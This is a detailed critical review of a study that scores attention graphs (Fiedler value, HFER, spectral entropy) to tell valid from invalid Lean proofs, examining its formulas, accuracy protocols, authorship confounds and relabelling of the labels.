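The Fiedler value is the only one of these scores that depends on attention alone. The others can change even if every attention weight stays the same. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, which concerns models that call outside software, also states that monitoring the Fiedler value requires no access to hidden states.

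Part of HFER doesn't depend on attention. The eigenvector at frequency 0 is always the same, so the energy there depends only on the average hidden state. In the example, that energy accounts for 12 of the 14 units. If HFER separates valid proofs from invalid ones, the difference could therefore come mainly from the hidden states. One could check this by recomputing HFER on a graph that is identical for all texts of the same length.

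### The hypothesis that coherent reasoning is smooth

Noël hypothesises that a model processing a valid argument combines information from the whole text in an orderly way. The attention graph should then be well connected (a high Fiedler value), and tokens that attend to each other should have similar hidden states (high smoothness and low HFER). An invalid argument should produce fragmented processing, with weaker connections and hidden states that change abruptly across the graph.

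Hidden states with low Dirichlet energy must mathematically have most of their energy at low frequencies, but this does not explain why a valid argument should produce such hidden states. Noël presents the method as a diagnostic based on correlation and leaves the mechanism to future work.

More smoothness can't always be better. Dirichlet energy reaches zero on a connected graph only when every token has the same hidden state, and then the hidden states no longer distinguish the tokens. *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (2025) discusses this as a known problem in graph neural networks, where repeated averaging between neighbours makes all the nodes alike. If the hypothesis is right, valid reasoning must be less smooth than this extreme.

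Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in texts that contain no argument. They gave Llama-3.2-3B twenty sequences of three-digit numbers from each of ten sources. Some sequences were constant, some repeated in cycles of up to 64 values, and others were chaotic. The simpler sequences produced better-connected graphs and less high-frequency energy, and the differences became clearer as the sequences grew longer. The broad trends held in four other models.

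So these scores can respond to how regular a text is, and a set of valid proofs could score well because it is more repetitive or predictable than the invalid set. However, the results for simple sequences only partly match Noël's pattern for valid proofs, because simple sequences had lower spectral entropy than complex ones, while Noël associates valid proofs with higher spectral entropy.

### Why attention sinks look like good connectivity

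The Fiedler value is 0.37 for A and 0.50 for B, so the matrix dominated by a sink counts as better connected. The third token shows why. In A, it puts half of its attention on itself, and cutting it off from the other two tokens removes edges with a total weight of only 0.25. In B, it puts almost all of its attention on the other two, so cutting it off removes 0.475.

The LLM-Check attention score ranks the matrices in the opposite order, with A above B. It is disputed whether high or low attention scores indicate suspect text. If high scores do, both scores flag A, but if low scores do, the attention score flags B while the other score still flags A.

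A strong sink makes the graph star-shaped, with the sink as the hub. Suppose every later token puts a weight of a on the first token and the rest on itself. Every edge then connects a token to the hub and has weight a/2. Splitting off a group of tokens means cutting each one's edge to the hub, so the total weight cut grows in proportion to the size of the group. For three or more tokens, the Fiedler value is a/2, however long the text is. If 90% of each later token's attention goes to the sink, the value is 0.45.

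That is close to the maximum. The last token in a text receives no attention from other tokens, so the total weight of its edges is at most 0.5, which limits the Fiedler value of the whole graph to 0.5 × N/(N − 1). For 100 tokens the limit is 0.505. Attention spread evenly over all the available tokens gives exactly 0.5. A high Fiedler value can therefore mean either that nearly all attention goes to one token or that it is spread evenly.

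A chain scores far worse than either. Suppose each of 100 tokens gives half of its attention to itself and half to the token before it. The Fiedler value is about 0.00025, because cutting a single edge of weight 0.25 splits the text in half. If each token instead gave the second half to the first token, forming a star, the value would be 0.25, a thousand times higher. But a sound derivation may well resemble a chain, with each step using the one before it, while a star centered on an opening marker may transfer almost no information. Real attention mixes both patterns across many heads, so the example doesn't predict how actual proofs will score.

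Bao and colleagues make two changes that affect sinks. First, they remove the opening marker, if there is one, and rescale each row of attention to sum to 1 again. This removes the most common sink but no others. Second, they compute the Fiedler value from the normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square roots of the two tokens' degrees. With self-attention included in the degrees, this version gives 0.40 for A and 0.91 for B, so normalising on its own makes the sink-dominated graph look even better connected.

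Sinks probably affect HFER as well, in the opposite direction. The highest-frequency eigenvector of a star graph is concentrated almost entirely on its hub, here the sink. With 100 tokens, 99% of the energy in the hub's hidden state falls at that frequency. If the sink's hidden state has a much larger norm than the others, HFER will be high and spectral entropy low, because most of the energy is at one high frequency. This could explain why Noël finds a correlation of −0.98 between HFER and spectral entropy at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. HFER at that layer would then largely measure the size of the sink's hidden state relative to the others.

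### What the calculation costs

Finding all the eigenvectors takes time proportional to N³, so doubling the length of a text makes this step about eight times slower. The Lanczos method is faster because it repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a vector and finds only k eigenvalues at the ends of the range, in time proportional to kN². With k = 50 on an A100, a data-centre GPU, Noël reports these timings:

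| Tokens | Full decomposition | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 10,000 | 47 seconds | 0.77 seconds |
| 32,000 (extrapolated) | about 5 minutes | about 5 seconds |

The extrapolated figures look optimistic. Cubic growth from the 10,000-token measurement would give about 26 minutes for the full method, and quadratic growth would give about 8 seconds for Lanczos. The timings also appear to cover a single matrix. If so, scoring every layer of a 32-layer model would take 32 times as long, although a calibrated detector needs only one layer.

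The scores differ in how much of the decomposition they need:

| Score | Uses hidden states | Needed from the decomposition | Noël's direction for valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | No | Second-smallest eigenvalue | Higher |
| Dirichlet energy | Yes | Nothing | None given |
| Smoothness | Yes | Largest eigenvalue | Higher |
| HFER | Yes | Half of the eigenvectors | Lower |
| Spectral entropy | Yes | All eigenvectors | Higher |

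Lanczos therefore suits the Fiedler value and smoothness. It helps much less with HFER, the score that Noël's cross-validation selected for six of his seven models. For a text of 10,000 tokens, HFER needs 5,000 eigenvectors, and k = 50 supplies 1% of them. Noël also says his fast version finds singular values of AᵀA, which are not the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, and it is unclear how he gets the graph scores from them. These problems matter little for proofs of a few hundred tokens, because the full decomposition is fast enough.

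### Do the reported values fit the definitions?

Some of Noël's published results do not follow from his formulas. The smallest discrepancy is in how he averages over heads. By default, he weights each head by its attention mass, the sum of all entries in its matrix. Every row sums to 1, so every head has a mass of N and receives the same weight, as Noël notes. Mass weighting and plain averaging should therefore give identical results, but for Llama-3.1-8B he reports a Cohen's d of 3.00 and an accuracy of 94.1% with mass weighting, and a d of 2.91 and an accuracy of 93.6% with plain averaging.

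Rounding is unlikely to cause a gap of that size. The masses would differ if the software first removed some attention, such as each token's attention to itself or all attention to the opening marker, without rescaling the rows. Heads that put a lot of weight on the removed entries would then contribute less. The paper doesn't describe such a step.

Some of the smoothness values Noël reports fall outside the range his definition allows. Dirichlet energy cannot be negative or exceed λ_N‖X‖², so smoothness must lie between 0 and 1. For invalid proofs, he reports a mean of −0.144 at layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini and 1.012 at layer 9 of Llama-3.2-3B. His definition rules out negative values, though he says they can occur in degenerate cases. Rounding might push a single value slightly out of range, but it would hardly shift the average of about 250 proofs this far.

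The value above 1 may come from an older formula. Noël's earlier *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "smoothness index" as E/‖X‖², which can exceed 1 and is higher for rougher hidden states. Several of the reported means fit this formula better. His lists of the best scores for each model include both energy and smoothness for eight combinations of model and layer. In all eight, whichever group of proofs, valid or invalid, has the higher mean energy also has the higher mean smoothness. For Qwen2.5-7B at layers 23 and 24, mean energy divided by mean smoothness is between 199 and 211 million for both groups, as expected if smoothness were energy divided by a nearly constant ‖X‖².

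If that is what happened, a high reported "smoothness" means rough hidden states, and the late-layer results for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B contradict the hypothesis they seem to support. But the evidence is mixed. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, Noël reports a negative correlation (−0.47) between energy and smoothness, as the published definition implies. The older formula can't produce negative values either.

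Skipping the symmetrising step would allow smoothness values above and below the range. If B is not symmetrised, so that L = D − A and every degree is 1, the published formula gives a smoothness of 1.26 for hidden states of 3, 1 and 2, and −0.26 for hidden states of 1, −1 and −1. Skipping the step is only a possible cause, and it would not by itself explain why energy and smoothness rise together.

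The reported Fiedler values also don't quite fit Noël's definition. For Llama-3.2-1B, he reports means of 0.536 for valid proofs at the first layer and 0.547 for valid human-written proofs at the last. Under his definition, only texts of about 15 tokens or fewer can reach 0.536, and four-fifths of the proofs in his set have at least 50 tokens. The normalised Laplacian would allow these values, since its Fiedler value can reach just over 1 for long texts. Noël uses the normalised Laplacian in *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (2025), but *Geometry of Reason* names the unnormalised Laplacian as its default.

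The documentation for *Spectral Trust Framework*, a software package that implements Noël's method, adds to the uncertainty. It describes the smoothness index as "normalized energy", which is closer to the older formula than to the one in *Geometry of Reason*. It also lists typical Fiedler values of about 1.0, or 2.0 with an option that removes each token's attention to itself. With L = D − W̄, removing self-attention changes nothing because it cancels out. With the normalised Laplacian, removing it raises the Fiedler value, but 2.0 is possible only for a text of two tokens. The documentation gives no formulas for the scores, so it doesn't establish which calculation produced the published numbers.

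The negative smoothness values, the Fiedler values above the limit and the gap between the two ways of averaging heads therefore remain unexplained. The scores may still separate the two groups of proofs, since a number can be a useful detector even if its published formula is wrong. But anyone who implements the formulas as written may get different values, and the meaning of a high smoothness score is uncertain until someone checks the calculation.

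## How well the graph scores separate valid from invalid formal proofs

The published scores in *Geometry of Reason* differ sharply between valid and invalid proofs, regardless of how they were calculated. Noël released the study in January 2026 and revised it in June for ICML, a machine-learning conference. His accuracies range from about 50% to 95.6%, depending on the model and how he chose the threshold.

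### The proofs and the models that read them

Lean is a proof assistant. A user states a theorem and then writes commands called tactics, which transform what remains to be proved until nothing is left. Lean accepts the proof only if every command succeeds and a small trusted core of the program confirms the result. A single tactic can carry out many steps. For example, `norm_num` evaluates numerical expressions automatically. The text of a Lean proof therefore often omits the intermediate statements, so a model given that text receives the commands but not their results.

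MiniF2F is a benchmark of 488 formal problems from mathematics competitions, from American high-school contests to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Noël used 454 theorems with proofs. People wrote 154 of the proofs, all valid, and a model wrote the other 300, which Lean rejected. He later moved 33 to 51 of the rejected proofs to the valid group, depending on the model, after the scores classified them as valid. The main results use these revised labels.

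Seven models processed the proofs: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and Mistral-7B. They have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and all are general-purpose rather than specialised theorem provers.

People or another model wrote these proofs, so the scores describe how the seven models read them and can't show whether an author reasoned badly. If a model instead rereads its own text after the same prompt, the causal mask makes its attention the same as when it wrote the text.

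### Accuracy under four protocols

Noël reports accuracy in four ways, which differ in how the labelled proofs influence the detector:

| Protocol | How the detector was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | Tuned on the same 454 proofs used for testing | 85.9–95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation | Score, layer and threshold chosen on about 363 proofs, tested on the other 91, five times over | 82.8–85.9% |
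| Single held-out split | Threshold chosen on a validation set, tested once on about 91 other proofs | 73.6–83.5% |
| Transfer | Threshold taken from another model | About 50% |

Always answering "invalid" would give about 57%.

The full-data figures are the least reliable guide to accuracy on new proofs, because the threshold was fitted to the same proofs it was tested on. Nested cross-validation avoids this by dividing the proofs into five parts and testing on each part in turn, using only the other four to make all choices. The single split also keeps its test proofs separate, but there are only 91 of them. Its lowest and highest results are 67 and 76 correct, with a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. Nested cross-validation therefore gives the best available estimate, about 83 to 86%.

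Noël attributes the gap between the first two rows to calibration rather than overfitting, because the detector's only parameter is its threshold. This doesn't fit his other results very well. Accuracy fell by at least eight points for each Llama model, but he found that moving the threshold by 10% changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points, so imprecise thresholds alone probably didn't cause the drop. The search also chooses a score and a layer, which may account for some of it.

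He also suggests that a user who calibrates on about 50 labelled proofs could expect 89 to 95% accuracy. But in cross-validation, calibrating on about 363 proofs gives at most 85.9% accuracy on the rest, so calibrating on 50 is unlikely to do better.

In cross-validation, the test proofs come from the same benchmark and the same mix of authors as the calibration proofs. Accuracy could be lower on proofs from another source, which none of the four protocols tests, so the cross-validated figure is not the worst case that Noël calls it.

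Thresholds don't transfer between models because the same score has a different scale in each one, even within one family. At layer 11 (counting from 0), a proof needs an HFER below 0.062 to count as valid under Noël's rule for Llama-3.2-1B, but below 0.131 under his rule for Llama-3.2-3B. The 1B model's cutoff would reject the average valid proof on the 3B model, which scores 0.106, and the 3B model's cutoff would accept the average invalid proof on the 1B model, which scores 0.107.

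This explains why accuracy falls to around 50%. A cutoff below both groups rejects nearly everything and gives about 57% accuracy. One above both accepts nearly everything and gives about 43%. The score can still rank proofs well within each model, but a user needs labels, or some other way to rescale the score, to turn that ranking into decisions.

Noël reports 100% accuracy on 12 proofs of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition, compared with 93% on standard competition problems. A detector that is right 93% of the time would get all 12 right about 42% of the time, so this result is not evidence that the method works better on hard problems.

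### Effect sizes

The largest effect for each model is well above the conventional standard of 0.8 for a large one:

| Model | Score and layer | Mean, valid | Mean, invalid | Size of Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value, 0 | 0.536 | 0.412 | 3.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER, 11 | 0.106 | 0.187 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER, 30 | 0.170 | 0.333 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy, 0 | 3.317 | 2.401 | 2.93 |
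| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER, 26 | 0.236 | 0.405 | 2.43 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, 25 | 0.438 | 0.076 | 3.30 |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, 26 | 0.639 | 0.354 | 2.09 |

Larger models do not show larger effects. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a higher d than Qwen2.5-7B, and the three Llama models have almost identical values. If the scores measured how well a model understands a proof, one might expect stronger models to separate valid from invalid proofs better, although an effect this large leaves little room for improvement.

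These values of d somewhat overstate the separation. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 3.00 would give an AUROC of 0.98. We can calculate the actual AUROC from the Mann–Whitney p-values that Noël reports, because the test and AUROC both count how often a score from one group exceeds a score from the other. For HFER at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the p-value of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶⁴ implies an AUROC of about 0.96, so the score misranks about 4% of pairs of one valid and one invalid proof, rather than 2%. For Mistral-7B's best score, the implied AUROC is about 0.90, compared with 0.93 if the scores were normally distributed.

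The tiny p-values add little. They show that the two groups differ, which is easy to establish with 454 proofs, but not why.

Combining two scores barely improves accuracy. The best two-score rule raises full-data accuracy from 93.4% to 93.8% for Phi-3.5-mini and from 85.9% to 86.1% for Mistral-7B. It makes no difference for Llama-3.1-8B, where the rule combines HFER at two layers.

Noël also tested Qwen-MoE-A2.7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks and each token passes through only a few of them. On a balanced sample of 100 proofs, the largest effect was 1.67, for spectral entropy at layer 14, with an accuracy of 83%. Noël compares this with about 3.0 for ordinary models, calls the difference a "sparsity penalty", and suspects that token routing causes it.

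However, the comparison mixes two samples. On all 454 proofs, the same model reached a d of 2.73, within the range of the seven ordinary models. For HFER at layer 22, d was 2.54 on the full set and 1.65 on the balanced sample. Balancing the groups should not change d much, and a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The balanced sample was probably harder in some other way, so the evidence for a sparsity penalty is weak.

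Noël also concludes that the method detects logic errors and calculation errors equally well, with effect sizes of 0.56 and 0.53. These correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, so the method doesn't detect either type well. The effect size for invalid proofs as a whole is three times as large, and it is unclear why, unless most of them have other kinds of faults or the comparison used different data.

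### Which score, layer and direction to use

Noël writes that the direction of the effects is the same across all architectures. His own tables contradict this. For each of the seven models, he lists the ten combinations of score and layer that best separate valid from invalid proofs. Counting the 70 entries by direction gives:

| Score | Valid proofs higher | Valid proofs lower |
|---|---|---|
| HFER | 0 | 15 |
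| Smoothness | 17 | 18 |
| Dirichlet energy | 7 | 5 |
| Spectral entropy | 6 | 1 |
| Fiedler value | 1 | 0 |

HFER is the only score that appears often and always differs in the same direction between valid and invalid proofs. Smoothness differs in each direction almost equally often. Valid proofs have lower smoothness in the middle layers of the Llama models, but higher in the late layers of Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B. The doubts about how Noël calculated smoothness make these differences harder to interpret, but anyone using the score still has to know which direction applies.

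The direction of the difference between valid and invalid proofs can even change between nearby layers of one model. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs have lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) but higher spectral entropy at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). Both effects are very large, so applying the layer 27 direction at layer 25 would rank almost every valid proof as more suspect than almost every invalid one.

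Whether a high score indicates valid or invalid output can also change with the task. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) applies the same scores to hallucinated tool calls, in which a model calls outside software incorrectly. That paper links high spectral entropy to hallucination, whereas *Geometry of Reason* links it to valid proofs.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the largest effect is in the Fiedler value at layer 0, the first layer. Each query and key in this layer depends only on one token and its position, so the attention weights depend only on which tokens the text contains and how they are arranged. The Fiedler value must therefore reflect the wording, length or layout of the proofs rather than any evaluation of the argument.

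The other models also show strong effects in the first layer. HFER at layer 0 has a d of 2.88 for both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and spectral entropy at layer 0 is the best score for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both scores use hidden states as well as attention, but at layer 0 the hidden states have passed through one layer at most. The best scores for Llama-3.1-8B also include smoothness at layers 8, 9 and 10. These early-layer results conflict with Noël's description of that model, in which valid and invalid proofs are indistinguishable in layers 0 to 10 and differences emerge as reasoning deepens.

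In that model, 156 of the 160 combinations of score and layer show a significant difference between the groups, even after a correction for multiple tests, so it is unlikely that Noël found his results by chance in a large search. The two groups of texts must also differ in some way that affects nearly all the scores, from the first layer on. Validity might contribute to this, but simpler differences between the texts would be enough to produce it.

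Mistral-7B's strongest signal is in smoothness rather than HFER. Its training, or something else about the model, is a more likely cause than its sliding window, which limits each token's attention to 4,096 tokens. Noël argues that the window is the cause and calls the finding "architectural determinism". But he gives typical proof lengths as under 1,000 tokens, and the window excludes nothing in texts that short. Phi-3.5-mini, which he lists as having ordinary full attention, also has its strongest signal in late-layer smoothness. Moreover, cross-validation selected HFER for Mistral-7B.

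### Use without labels and comparison with trained probes

Someone without labelled proofs has to guess which score and layer to use, and whether high or low values indicate an invalid proof. Judging by these tables, the best guess is that a proof is suspect if its HFER is high in a middle or late layer. Cross-validation also selected HFER from these layers for every model except Phi-3.5-mini. But this guess is based on labelled MiniF2F proofs, so testing it on the same proofs doesn't show how well it would work on others.

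Noël's comparison with trained probes gives some idea of how much the guess lowers AUROC. Calibrating on 50 labels raised his score's AUROC from 0.923 to 0.962, which a new threshold alone could not have done. The higher figure matches the AUROC that his p-value implies for HFER at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, where HFER has its largest effect in that model, so he may have used the labels to pick that layer. If he picked it using all 454 proofs instead, 0.962 is somewhat optimistic for a user who has only 50.

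The calibrated score also beat the linear probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.949, but this doesn't show that the single score is better. The probe's 363 training labels are 80% of the set, which leaves 91 proofs for testing. With 91 proofs, an AUROC of about 0.95 has a standard error of around 0.02. Even if every proof were tested once, the standard error would be about 0.01. The results suggest that one well-chosen score does about as well as a simple probe trained on seven times as many labels.

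### Comparison with other training-free signals

The graph scores separate the proofs better than plain summaries of attention. On Llama-3.1-8B, HFER had a d of 3.00, compared with 1.36 for row entropy averaged over heads and layers, 1.53 for the Gini coefficient (a measure of how unequal the attention weights are), and 1.76 for the average of each row's largest weight. The comparison may favour HFER, because Noël chose its layer based on the results but averaged the simpler measures over all layers. Judging by their p-values, he also seems to have computed the simpler measures on a smaller sample, perhaps 150 proofs.

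But two signals that don't use attention weights at all did slightly better than HFER:

| Signal | AUROC on the proofs | Success when choosing among 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| HFER | 0.962 | 34.2% |
| Log-probability | 0.979 | 29.8% |
| Token entropy | 0.971 | 30.4% |
| Combination | – | 37.1% |

Log-probability measures the likelihood the model assigns to the proof's tokens, given the text before each one. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are. Both come from the same pass through the model, and neither requires storing attention matrices or choosing a layer.

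Log-probability's lead of 0.017 is small, but it weakens the case for using attention to classify these proofs. Log-probability also came within 0.002 of the outside hallucination probe, which was trained on millions of labels, so a detector can do very well on this test set just by measuring how predictable the text is. The valid and invalid proofs must differ strongly in predictability, and HFER may partly reflect the same difference.

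HFER's best result is in the second column of the table. In this experiment, a model generates 16 candidate proofs for each problem, and the signal selects one. The percentage is the share of problems for which the selected proof is correct. HFER did better than both alternatives, and combining the signals did better still, so HFER probably contains some information that the model's token probabilities lack.

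The order of the signals changes because the two tests make different comparisons. AUROC compares every valid proof with every invalid one, including proofs of different theorems by different authors. Log-probability can do well on this test just by reflecting how easy the theorem is or how familiar the style is. In the second test, all 16 candidates address the same theorem and come from the same model, so those differences largely disappear. The second test is more relevant to selecting proofs.

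The advantage is modest, though. If the test used all 488 problems in the benchmark, each percentage would have a standard error of about two points. In the ICML abstract, Noël gives the improvement as 4.4 to 6.6 points. The lower figure matches the lead over log-probability, but the lead over token entropy was only 3.8 points. How good 34.2% is also depends on how many problems had at least one correct candidate, since no selection method can succeed on the others.

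Lean can check all 16 candidates, so a score is useful mainly when checking is slow or often fails for technical reasons. In a related ICLR version of the paper, Noël presents the scores as "soft assurances" that could guide a search for proofs. He also proposes using them as a reward signal for training models. That would be riskier because training would reward any text that produces the right attention pattern, even if the proof is invalid, and the accuracies above come from proofs that nobody had optimised to score well.

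## Whether the proof result reflects validity, authorship or labelling

The valid and invalid proofs in Noël's data differ in more than validity. People wrote all 154 proofs initially labelled valid, and a model wrote all 300 that Lean rejected. Noël then relabelled some of the rejected proofs as valid because his scores had classified them that way. The two groups probably also differ in wording and length. Any of these differences could produce a large gap in the scores, even if the scores did not depend on logic.

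### Human and model authorship

Under the original labels, the valid proofs are exactly the ones written by people, so a detector that responded only to human writing would be 100% accurate.

The relabelling weakens this overlap only slightly. It moves 33 to 51 model-written proofs into the valid group, depending on which model processes them, and leaves the invalid group entirely model-written. On the revised labels, a detector that identified only authorship would still score between 88.8% (for Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini) and 92.7% (for Qwen2.5-7B). The cross-validated accuracies are all lower, at 82.8 to 85.9%, so they can't show that the scores respond to validity rather than authorship.

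Noël ran two controls for authorship. The first compared 16 of the relabelled proofs, which he regards as sound, with 16 randomly chosen proofs that contain genuine logical errors. All 32 were model-written, with the same authorship and prompting, and Lean had rejected them all. The Fiedler value at the last layer separated the groups with a d of 1.30 (p = 0.002), but no other score reached significance. Noël calls the result suggestive rather than definitive and attributes the lack of other significant effects to the small sample.

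Although the sample is small, with 16 proofs per group, a standard test would detect a true d of 1.0 almost four times in five and a true d of 3 practically every time. A score that missed significance must have had an observed d below about 0.7. HFER therefore seems to separate sound from faulty proofs much less well when a model wrote all of them.

How the 16 sound proofs were selected is also a problem. They came from the proofs that the scores had classified as valid, so their scores already resembled those of human proofs. Other scores correlated with the selecting score would then differ between the groups too, even if the 16 proofs were no sounder than the rest. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Fiedler value correlates at −0.29 with HFER and 0.42 with smoothness, so selection could explain part of the difference. Oddly, though, the selecting score itself did not separate the groups.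 Noël may have tested it at a different layer or in a different model, but he doesn't name the model or say how many combinations he tried.

The second control changes the logic of proofs written by humans. Noël made 40 corrupted versions of human proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas, then ran them through Llama-3.2-1B. HFER at the last layer rose from 0.331 to 0.378, an effect size (d) of 1.10. He tested four scores at two layers each, and all eight differences were significant, with effect sizes between 0.90 and 1.17.

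This is better evidence that the scores respond to something other than authorship. But the corrupted proofs still score quite differently from the model-written invalid ones. Three of the eight combinations also appear in the main results, which allows a comparison:

| Score and layer | Human proofs | Corrupted human proofs | Invalid proofs in the main set | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
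| HFER, last | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0.450 | 39% |
| Spectral entropy, last | 3.012 | 2.790 | 2.550 | 48% |
| Smoothness, 6 | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 55% |

Corrupting the logic moves the scores about half the way, or somewhat less for HFER. The remaining gap could reflect authorship, or the model's own errors could be worse than the ones Noël introduced. The difference is large for detection, since a d of 1.10 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, compared with 0.97 for the d of 2.66 that the same score has in the main results.

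The corruption also changed more than the logic. Deleting a step shortens a proof, and the scores depend on length. Bao and colleagues found that spectral entropy rose with length in their number sequences, while HFER mostly fell. If proofs behave the same way, shortening them should raise HFER and lower spectral entropy, as happened in this control. Substituting a lemma changes the length much less, but it may make the text less predictable. Noël reports the two kinds of corruption together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

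The comparison group is not ideal either, because it contains all 154 human proofs rather than just the 40 that were corrupted. Deleting the only step of a one-step proof leaves nothing, so the corrupted set probably has fewer very short proofs than the full set. Comparing each corrupted proof with its own original would solve this. Making similar edits that leave the proof valid, such as replacing a lemma with an equivalent one, would also help. If those edits moved the scores just as much, the scores would be responding to the editing rather than to the errors.

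The proof-search experiment arguably controls for authorship better, because the same model writes all 16 candidates. Choosing a candidate by HFER succeeds 34.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for choosing at random. Authorship can't explain that improvement, and neither can relabelling if success means that Lean accepts the proof, which is the usual criterion in such tests.

However, log-probability and token entropy, which don't use attention, each achieve about two-thirds of HFER's gain over random choice. The candidates may also differ in length, and Noël doesn't report how well a simple rule such as choosing the shortest one would do. The experiment suggests that HFER carries some information about correctness within one author's work, but much less than an effect size of 3 implies.

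### Relabelling and "Platonic validity"

Noël distinguishes between two kinds of validity. A proof has compiler validity if Lean accepts it, and "Platonic validity" if its reasoning is coherent, whether or not Lean accepts it. Among the proofs that Lean rejected but his scores classified as valid, he found many that looked sound, and he concluded that the scores track Platonic validity.

Lean rejects some sound proofs, so correcting labels is reasonable in principle. But the scores determined which labels Noël reconsidered. He inspected rejected proofs that the scores had classified as valid, and relabelling one of these turns a detector error into a success. The roughly 250 other rejected proofs may also include sound ones that failed for technical reasons. Relabelling those would turn successes into errors, but he doesn't report looking for them. It would be fairer to have raters judge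 all 300 rejected proofs without seeing the scores.

The relabelling also differs between models. The revised set has 205 valid proofs for Llama-3.2-1B but only 187 for Qwen2.5-7B, so at least 18 proofs are labelled valid for Llama and invalid for Qwen. A proof's soundness can't depend on the model, so some of these labels must be wrong.

Noël points out that the sets of relabelled proofs overlap substantially across the seven models. This shows that the scores depend on something the proofs have in common, but that may not be soundness. All seven models processed the same texts, so the overlap could also arise if the scores reflected how short or conventionally written a proof is.

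He also had two raters independently classify 51 of the relabelled proofs by why Lean had rejected them:

| Reason for rejection | Share | Number of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, with minor structural issues | 37.3% | 19 |
| Missing imports or other environment problems | 27.5% | 14 |
| Timeout or other computational limit | 13.7% | 7 |
| Incomplete, with the model admitting failure | 13.7% | 7 |
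| Syntax or version problems | 7.8% | 4 |

The raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.) This shows that the raters were consistent, but it doesn't show that their scores were accurate. All 51 proofs had already passed the detector, so we can't tell from the audit whether sound proofs are more common among them than among the other rejected proofs.

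The audit doesn't fully support the new labels either. Noël counts the first two categories, 64.8% of the proofs, as logically structured and rejected only on technical grounds, but the revised totals include every relabelled proof as valid. Some of the proofs that timed out or had syntax errors may well be sound, but a timeout only means that Lean stopped before it finished checking the proof. The incomplete proofs are the hardest to justify counting as valid, because an unfinished proof does not establish its theorem.

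Noël also suggests, in a section on cognitive interpretation, that rejected proofs with low HFER are "confidently wrong", meaning that the model processes them smoothly despite their errors. A rejected proof's low score could mean that Lean rejected a sound proof or that the model was overconfident about an unsound one, so the score can't be evidence for one explanation over the other.

### How much the relabelling raises accuracy

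For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported accuracy of 94.1% corresponds to 427 correct classifications out of 454. Noël had relabelled 39 proofs for this model. If the detector classified all 39 as valid, as the relabelling procedure suggests, then restoring their original labels turns them into errors and leaves 388 correct classifications, or 85.5%.

Restoring all 39 labels is too strict if some of the proofs are sound. The audit suggests some intermediate cases, assuming that its percentages apply to this model:

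| Relabelled proofs counted as invalid again | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.1% |
| Incomplete proofs, about 5 | 93.0% |
| Proofs outside the first two audit categories, about 14 | 91.0% |
| All 39 | 85.5% |

The majority-class baseline, which always answers "invalid", is 57% accurate on the revised labels and 66% accurate on the original ones. The detector therefore beats it by about 37 percentage points on the revised labels and 19 on the original ones.

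Relabelling raises the effect sizes too, because it moves the proofs with the most valid-looking scores out of the invalid group. For HFER at the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the published means imply that the 51 relabelled proofs average about 0.335, almost the same as human proofs (0.331). The remaining model-written proofs average 0.450. Moving the 51 back to the invalid group would reduce d from 2.66 to roughly 1.8, if the scores vary by similar amounts within each of these three groups.

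These means also count against a pure authorship explanation. If the scores depended only on who wrote a proof, 51 model-written proofs would probably not score so much like human ones. Selecting the lowest scores from a single broad distribution would normally produce values just below the cutoff, not an average that matches the human proofs. The 51 probably share some property with the human proofs, which might be validity or something simpler, such as brevity.

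It is unclear which labels Noël used for cross-validation. He says that the main results use corrected labels and notes this in many of his tables, but not in the cross-validation tables. The cross-validated accuracy is very close to the accuracy obtained by undoing the relabelling for both Llama-3.1-8B (85.9% and 85.5%) and Llama-3.2-1B (83.9% and 84.4%). This is consistent with cross-validation on the original labels, which would explain why accuracy fell so much for the Llama models. The match is much worse for Mistral-7B (83.9% and 78.0%), although a threshold chosen for the original labels could do better than one chosen for the revised labels.

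The interpretation of the study's best accuracy estimates depends on which labels cross-validation used. If it used the revised labels, the detector beats the baseline by 26 to 29 points, but the scores helped create those labels. If it used the original labels, the lead is 17 to 20 points. Those labels are independent of the scores but match authorship exactly, so the test would measure how well the scores separate human proofs from model-written ones.

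### Separation in the first layer and in short proofs

If the scores reflected an evaluation of the argument, the separation should become stronger as the model processes the text. In the three Llama models, it is nearly complete from the start:

| Model | d for HFER at the first layer | Largest d for HFER at a later layer in the published lists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.00 | 2.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.88 | 2.97 |
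| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.88 | 3.00 |

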